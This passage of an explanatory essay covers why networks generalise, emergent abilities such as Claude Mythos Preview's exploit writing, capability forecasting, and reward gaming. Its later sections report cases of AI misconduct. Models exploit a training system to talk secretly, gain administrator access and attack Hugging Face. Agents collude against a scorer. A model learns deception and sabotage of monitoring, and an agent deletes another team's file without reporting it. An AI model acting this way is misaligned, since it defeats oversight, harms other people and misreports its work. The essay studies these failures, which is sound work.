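Here a and b are constants. The true K cannot be computed in general, so the researchers estimated it by how well a compression method could shorten the function's table of outputs. The bias matters because it roughly cancels the growth in the number of functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a range eight times as wide. The altered networks still learned every training row, but they did significantly worse on the remaining rows when the target was simple. This is better evidence than a correlation, though widening the range may have changed other things too. The networks were also tiny. Furman likes the paper's ideas but has doubts about its interpretation of the theory.

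There is now also a theorem that links weight decay to program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. For functions of high complexity, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute f, measured in units of the smallest possible weight, approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

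A function whose shortest program is about a million bits long would need roughly 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size. Shrinking the weights therefore favours short programs, which is consistent with weight decay favouring the circles over memorised sums. But the comparison with Solomonoff's learner applies only to the best possible setting of the weights, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find.

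*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that most proofs of simplicity bias hold only in restricted settings. It measures simplicity by how strongly a network's function curves, and finds that this measure tracks generalisation across several architectures and data sets. A commenter on Furman's essay argues that if a universal preference for simplicity were the full explanation, the choice of architecture should matter less than it does.

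A more basic difficulty is that a program's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Sorting takes one word in a language that has a `sort` command and ten lines in one that doesn't. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias, and reports no known theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model to how well it generalises. Networks seem to have a bias towards some kind of simplicity that helps them generalise, but it is much less certain that the bias is towards short programs in particular.

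### What singular learning theory would add

A space of programs is hard to define because replacing one character can change everything a program does. A network's behaviour, however, changes smoothly with its weights. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the modular-addition network was partly memorising answers and partly using circles to compute them, with no moment at which one program replaced the other.

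Furman hopes that singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, can help. The theory studies weight settings at which some changes to the weights don't affect what the network computes. For example, if a neuron never becomes active, its outgoing weights can take any value, and the network behaves like a smaller one without that neuron. So two networks with the same number of weights can differ in how many of those weights affect what they compute.

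The theory measures this with a learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the share of weight settings with loss within ε of the best shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, ignoring a smaller correction. If ε is 0.01, that share is about 0.01 for a solution with λ = 1 and about 0.0001 for one with λ = 2. The first occupies 100 times the volume, so a learner that weighs all settings by how well they fit will favour it. A solution is simple in this sense if it doesn't need finely tuned weights, and the measure doesn't require choosing a programming language.

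Researchers have begun to connect this to actual programs. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) describes a Turing machine whose code can be a blend of instructions, each with a probability, so that one program can change gradually into another. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) uses such a machine to relate a program's internal structure to the geometry around it, including the effect of occasional errors in reading its code. If similar results held for ordinary networks, researchers could say what it means for two sets of weights to contain the same program, and perhaps which programs training will favour. The main theorems so far concern Bayesian learning, which takes all weight settings into account at once. Gradient descent follows a single path and can behave very differently, as parity shows.

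### The same sums by another route

Even for modular addition, a developer who knows the task can't tell which method a network will learn. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained networks much like the one with the circles and found that many of them used a different algorithm. This algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it finds the point halfway between them and reads off the answer assigned to that point. For 100 and 50 the halfway point is 75, and the answer there is 37, because twice 75 is 150, which wraps around to 37. Changing the network's width, or how strongly it used attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions), could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Quanta Magazine reported that the team could identify a version of one of these two algorithms in only about 40% of cases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm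 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are variants of one more abstract method, so the variety may be smaller than it seems. Still, researchers recognised what the algorithms had in common only after analysing the trained networks.

Modular addition also has a complete specification, since all 12,769 answers are known, so an incomplete criterion can't explain why the method was a surprise. The specification covered only the answers, and the search determined the method. The surprise is harmless here because anyone can check that the network gets every pair right, whichever algorithm it uses.

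There are too many arithmetic problems to test a language model on all of them, so developers have to guess how it will do on the rest. Their guess depends on the method they think it uses. A developer who assumed that Llama subtracts column by column, as children learn to, would expect its mistakes to involve borrowing. But if Llama combines the outputs of thousands of partial rules, it can make a mistake wherever those rules only weakly favor the right answer, and developers can't tell where that is from the question or the training data.

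## Where do abilities that nobody trained for come from?

Meta trained Llama mainly to predict text, and the partial rules for arithmetic formed during that training. Language models often learn skills that their developers didn't specifically train them for, and some of these matter much more than subtraction.

### What predicting text involves

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model. The network reads an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.05 for a probability of 95%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The average loss over a text is the model's log-perplexity on that text.

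Suppose the training text contains "226 − 68 =". A model that has learned only that a three-digit number comes next must spread its probability evenly over 900 candidates, so its loss on the answer is log 900, or about 6.8. A model that can subtract, and gives 158 a probability of 95%, has a loss of about 0.05. Gradient descent therefore tends to strengthen whatever weights help with subtraction, although subtraction isn't part of the objective. It tends to strengthen chess ability in the same way, because that helps predict the next move in the record of a game. Corrected code often follows a bug report on a programmers' forum, and a model that can find the bug will predict the correction better than one that has learned only what corrections usually look like.

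In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki contrasts AI with older software, whose makers used a separate technique for each capability. AI developers also have many methods, Pachocki writes, but these mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a lot of data.

Learning a single skill barely changes the average loss. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a subtraction, learning to subtract lowers the average loss by about 0.00007, which a developer watching the average would not notice.

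Skills can also combine. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far more than any developer could write tests for, and many may never occur in the training text. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 theory by Arora and Goyal that explains the sudden appearance of new abilities through such combinations.

After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Reinforcement learning also teaches general skills. For example, a model that has learned to split a long programming job into parts and test each one can probably do the same on jobs it wasn't trained on.

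The log-perplexity criterion leaves a different gap from GenProg's tests. A low value does show that a model predicts text well, but the developer can't tell from it what else the model can do as a result.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at computer security. Anthropic first gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

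Attacking software requires discovering a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and developing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner never authorised. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at discovering vulnerabilities than at developing exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

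That explanation is plausible. De Gouw and colleagues found the fault in TimSort by working out which inputs would break a rule that the code relied on, and security researchers look for vulnerabilities in much the same way. Turning a flaw into an exploit is a long programming job with a clear test of success. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting flaws and fixing them, so it would be hard to train a model to fix flaws without also making it somewhat better at exploiting them.

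Outsiders can't check the claim because they can't see the training data. Even if the model wasn't explicitly trained in security, its training text probably included years of published security research, and ordinary coding exercises may have taught it much of the skill indirectly. If the security skills came from general gains, one would expect the model's other abilities to have improved at the same time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that they did, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. This is indirect evidence, since Anthropic could also have improved both separately.

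Two new benchmarks give a better idea of the size of the jump. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the existing public tests were too easy to measure its abilities, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 known flaws, and no other model reached that level on any of them under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, it succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

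*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, put these results in the context of earlier progress by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and plotting it over time. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

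Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering vulnerabilities less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with that much spending. In the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

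The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar overall judgement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The tenfold rise on ExploitGym looks like a new ability, while a result seven months ahead of trend looks like an expected ability that arrived early. Both descriptions can be right, for reasons that emerged in an older debate about language models.

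### Twenty steps in a row

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. The researchers concluded that extrapolating from smaller models was not enough to predict such abilities. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On each task, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved quickly. Other researchers worried that dangerous abilities might appear in the same way.

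Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method might create the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that scores such as exact match, which give no credit for an almost correct answer, rose sharply with scale, while the probability the models assigned to the correct tokens improved smoothly.

A pass mark makes any steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this generally with an underlying score z that grows with the logarithm of a model's scale s, so that z = a log s + b, and a benchmark that records only whether z is above a threshold. Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the last, have underlying scores of 35, 45 and 55. If the threshold is 50, the benchmark records fail, fail, pass.

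Long tasks produce a similar jump without any threshold. If a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps:

| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

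A count of correct steps would show modest progress, from 16 to 19.8, even though the model had gone from almost never finishing a task to finishing tasks reliably.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. If a model gets 90% of steps right but corrects half of its mistakes, it effectively gets 95% right, and its chance of completing the whole task rises from 12% to 36%. A general improvement in checking its own work could therefore appear as a new ability on many long tasks at once.

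ExploitBench gives partial credit by checking 16 intermediate achievements for each flaw. All the models tested could trigger the flaws. Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards got part of the way to a full exploit, and Mythos Preview was the only model that regularly completed one. So progress was visible before the jump in completed exploits, although Cheng and colleagues still describe one of the later stages as a "cliff".

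The jump is real for anyone who needs the whole task done, because an exploit that is 90% finished doesn't break into anything. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument matters more for prediction. If the steps improve smoothly, a developer who measures them has a chance of predicting the jump. But the developer first has to think of the task, know its steps and have a test for each.

### Some skills do arrive suddenly

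The choice of metric explains only part of the pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, reports that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in a network's internal activity during a single training run.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports an earlier proposal that a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly. If there are 10,000 skills and each lowers the average loss by 0.0001, the loss curve looks smooth even though it is made up of small jumps. In this study, the jumps occurred when attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention, learned a particular pattern. Chance partly determined when a model learned each skill, though larger models learned them sooner on average.

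The researchers also changed the activity of a few heads in models that couldn't yet do a task, and the models could then do it, so most of what the task required must already have been in place. Testing the models' answers would not have revealed this progress until the last piece formed, much as the modular-addition network failed on unseen pairs while its circles were forming. Examining the inside of a network might therefore give some warning of a new ability, at least where researchers know which heads to look at.

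The philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks the argument over metrics misses the point. Havlík regards the abilities as emergent in the sense used in physics and chemistry, meaning that they arise from many simple parts acting together and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of the parts. Part of Havlík's case is that networks, like the weather, are extremely sensitive to small differences. In one experiment that Havlík cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could alter the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights.

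That sensitivity is real, but it doesn't show that abilities are unpredictable. The fifty copies of ResNet-50 started from different weights, yet their accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly varied. Systems other than neural networks can also behave in ways that their parts don't reveal. For example, nobody can tell just by looking at the table for the five-state busy beaver that it will run for 47 million steps.

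### Predicting scores from smaller models

Developers can't train a frontier model several times to see how it turns out, so they train small ones and extrapolate. The oldest method uses scaling laws, formulas that relate the loss to the size of the network, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. These formulas predict the loss well, but users care about what the model can do.

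Some researchers add a second formula that converts the predicted loss into a score on a particular task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that predictions of task scores have been much noisier and less reliable than predictions of the loss. This is partly because training after pretraining can give very different abilities to models that used similar amounts of computing power.

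Others predict the score directly from the training budget. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula for doing so and supports it with 130 experiments on twelve common benchmarks, using models with up to 17 billion weights. But a single formula may not suit every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale, while scores on others level off or fall. It instead trains another neural network to predict the scores from a model's past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

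An error of two points is impressive, but all these methods need a benchmark for the ability being predicted, and the last also needs earlier scores. In early 2026 they could have helped predict a score on an existing security test, but they couldn't have revealed a skill that the available tests were too easy to measure.

### OpenAI's loss and what came with it

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code held out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%, then to 47%. One could not infer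 from the rise from 40% to 47% that the last model would make mathematical discoveries.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark and points out that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Log-perplexity leaves out both, so nobody could match abilities to losses partly because the loss doesn't determine them.

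Even the loss didn't follow its old trend. The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line in February would have expected a drop of less than 0.02 by November, but at the new rate the drop was nearly 0.12.

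It is debatable how surprising this should have been. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objects that METR left out the most ordinary explanation, that the steep line is mostly delayed progress arriving all at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. This explanation fits the timing, but gw presents it as the default hypothesis, not as established. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may instead be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

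Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a later METR note about why the loss broke from its trend while two broader measures of ability, the ECI and the MCI, did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, a difference that the loss on a fixed text doesn't measure.

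### Which ability, and when?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked how well people had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that forecasting experts and the public had underestimated it the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but his own predictions for mathematics and programming were still much too low.

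Shorter forecasts have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers to a survey with what happened by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a security benchmark. This table combines some of both sets of results:

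| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (survey median) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| An unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median AI researcher, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

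Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as those for other models.

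The second reason is that repeated doubling adds few percentage points at first. If a score doubles every few months, it might go from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. The first three doublings add 14 points and look unimpressive, but the next two add 48. Todd had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when on such a curve it is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. People misjudge the 20-step task in a similar way, because most of the progress on the individual steps happens while the score for the whole task is still low.

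In every row of the table, people had named the ability in advance but were wrong about the date or the size of the gain. The researchers who gave a median of 2054 expected a machine to need about three more decades to solve a famous problem, and it took less than two years. The same is largely true of Mythos Preview. Anthropic may not have aimed for the exploit-writing skill, but it had already tested Opus 4.6 for it, and Epoch AI could draw a trend line because other groups had been measuring such skills for years. People were surprised by how soon the skill arrived and how strong it was. An error of seven months can still do harm if software companies needed that time to fix their products.

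Forecasting records can only include abilities that somebody thought to ask about, so surprise that an ability exists at all is harder to find in them. Astra's ability to write the weights of a working neural network seems to have been this kind of surprise. A better trend line wouldn't have helped predict it, because there were no earlier scores to plot.

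## Why do trained models pick up habits and shortcuts that nobody wanted?

Models also pick up habits their developers don't want. In late 2025 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, started mentioning goblins in answers that had nothing to do with them. A habit like this can begin when the reward used in training favours something its designers didn't intend, or when a model learns to do something in one kind of situation and then does it in others, where nobody rewarded it. Both seem to have contributed to ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

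### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025, though it may have begun earlier. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check for those words too. Since the launch, mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed, since a rare word can still be rare after nearly tripling in frequency.

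A few months later, GPT-5.4 produced a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per Nerdy response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

Selecting a personality adds written instructions to the conversation. The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which explains some of the whimsy, but the passages OpenAI published don't mention goblins. OpenAI had also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The investigators used the coding agent Codex to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked,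 the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers that contained either word.

A slight preference can have a large effect when training applies it repeatedly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 10%. After 50 rounds, the odds are about 117 times what they were (1.1^50), and roughly one answer in ten mentions a goblin.

That explains the goblins in Nerdy but not those elsewhere, because OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked it during training with and without those instructions. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from different starting levels, probably because one network produces the answers in every style and the instructions are only part of the text it processes. A change to the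 weights that makes goblins more likely after one set of instructions can easily make them more likely after another, unless something in training counteracts it.

OpenAI then made the problem worse by reusing the model's answers. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to reproduce example answers, and some of OpenAI's examples came from its own earlier models. When those answers mentioned goblins, the next model learned to mention them too. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. After investigating further, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

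OpenAI found the connection with Nerdy about four months after the first measurements in November. It retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and although it never came with a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it, beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

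The evidence about the reward is fairly direct, since it comes from comparing answers to the same problems. The evidence for the spread is weaker, because OpenAI inferred it from two rates that rose together, and something else in training might have raised both. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would be a more conclusive test, but OpenAI doesn't report having done that.

### A photograph hidden in a map

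A goblin can be irritating, but a playful answer that mentions one is still playful. Reward gaming is a more serious failure, in which a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, many of them examples of reward gaming. Sixteen are new and come from the researchers involved, and the rest come from publications and interviews. Like the collection on digital evolution that it follows, it can't show how common such behaviour is.

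One of the published cases concerns CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image. In 2017 Chu and colleagues studied a version that worked with aerial photographs and maps. One network, G, turned a photograph x into a map, and a second network, F, turned the map back into a photograph. Training lowered the difference between the rebuilt photograph and the original:

‖F(G(x)) − x‖

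Another part of the training checked that G's output looked like a real map. The idea was that G would have to learn what the photograph showed, such as which patches were buildings, because otherwise F couldn't rebuild the photograph.

But a map leaves out most of what is in a photograph. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map. F shouldn't have been able to restore the dots, yet the rebuilt photograph had them in the right places. G had recorded the dots in the map as colour variations too faint for a person to see, and F had learned to read them.

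Faint variations can hold a lot of information. If G can shift each of a pixel's three colour values by one step out of 256, a map of 256 by 256 pixels can carry 196,608 hidden bits, about as much data as a small compressed photograph. This code required no design or planning, because gradient descent adjusted both networks to lower the same loss, and the loss didn't restrict how the details got from one to the other.

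### Hide-and-seek with a faulty simulator

Sometimes the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw. Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned rewards for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. The first playground had no edges, and the hiders, who got a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, so they always won. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

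After that, the agents developed the kind of play the researchers had hoped for. Hiders wedged blocks into the entrances of rooms, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But the agents also found faults in the simulated physics. Because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, seekers learned to bring a box up to a locked ramp, jump on top of the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle went through the wall and out of the playground, where the seekers couldn't use it.

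Like the overflow in the aircraft-landing simulation, these faults came to light because exploiting them raised the score.

### Every story ends in a wedding

The account most like the goblins that Dharna and colleagues retell comes from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. His team trained a language model to write positive text, scoring it with a reward model, a second network that had learned from people's judgements to estimate how positive a piece of writing was. The team accidentally trained the language model for too long against this score, and it began steering every story it was given towards a wedding party.

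The transitions were usually reasonable, though at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano's explanation was that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so a wedding scored best however the story began. The tests used only prompts from fiction, so it is unclear how the model would have continued other kinds of text.

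The reward alone can explain why weddings turned up everywhere, because the preference for them applied to whatever the model wrote. The preference for goblins applied only to Nerdy answers, so the reward doesn't by itself explain why goblins also appeared in other answers.

### When cheating succeeds during training

Reward gaming tends to reinforce itself, because a cheat that works raises the score and training strengthens whatever raised it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a serious example in which OpenAI models exploited weaknesses in an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued the training,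 but days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. They then got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers to a test.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Rogero argues that by training the models during the two months when their exploits were succeeding, OpenAI reinforced the habit of looking for exploits together. One would expect reinforcement learning to have this effect, but we can't tell from the incident how much of the behaviour came from that training and how much would have happened anyway.

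### The coin at the end of the level

A reward can also be correct on every training example and still produce the wrong behaviour. The standard example is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles and enemies.

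This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, just as two different rules can agree on ten labelled rows of a truth table. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, but nothing in the training levels favoured one rule over the other. Putting the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels made the failure less common.

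Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The networks did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This seems closer to CoinRun than to reward gaming, which is how Rogero classifies it, because the labels were right and nothing was wrong with the score. In both cases, a developer who looked only at the reward or the labels would find no error.

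### A narrow lesson that spread

The CoinRun agent at least kept doing something it had done throughout its training. Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate. It occurs when training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on subjects the training did not cover.

In a study reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues took well-behaved language models and fine-tuned them on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. As expected, the models learned to write insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they also began to give toxic and other harmful responses to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-4o gave such responses about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions.

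Two control experiments help narrow down the cause. The effect didn't appear when the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. It also didn't appear when the examples contained insecure code but presented it as educational material. Since only the reason for writing the insecure code had changed, what a model learns from an example seems to depend on what sort of assistant would have given that answer. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's program without saying so is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same flaws for a security class is being helpful. This is an interpretation of the controls, not something the researchers could see directly in the weights.

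Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples deliberately. Later in 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model could reach the same state by learning to cheat on the kind of coding tasks Anthropic uses in real training. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, so it didn't start from quite the same point as an ordinary model. Once it cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six evaluations. According to Rogero, the misbehaviour included deception, disrupting monitoring systems and sabotaging safety research.

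The bad behaviour had spread well beyond the training that caused it. Anthropic then tried to correct the model with further training based on human feedback. This removed the behaviour from casual chats, but the improvement did not carry over to more complex tasks.

A more successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is now following instructions, much as in the educational version of the insecure code, and the bad behaviour spreads less. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why this works and that researchers have found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it only as one defence among several.

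Cheating can also spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, using 20,111 AI agents running on six frontier models, in which agents could see a record of their teammates' work. In one set-up, the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

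The agents then took the habit to new tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record. Labelling a cheat as rejected didn't help much, since most agents still copied it. Vaid varied what the agents saw, not their weights, so a developer could presumably stop this kind of spread by removing the cheat from the record, which is much easier than removing a habit from the weights.

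### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published results for 20 of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model worked as an agent on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

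The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
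| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so we can't tell whether the model cheats more than GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be chance. All these developers rely on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't make frequent cheating unavoidable. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

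The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models, which can presumably find more ways to cheat, do cheat more. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between a model's capability and how readily it cheated, and its researchers think that training methods are responsible. Rogero cites two comparisons in which stronger models generally cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

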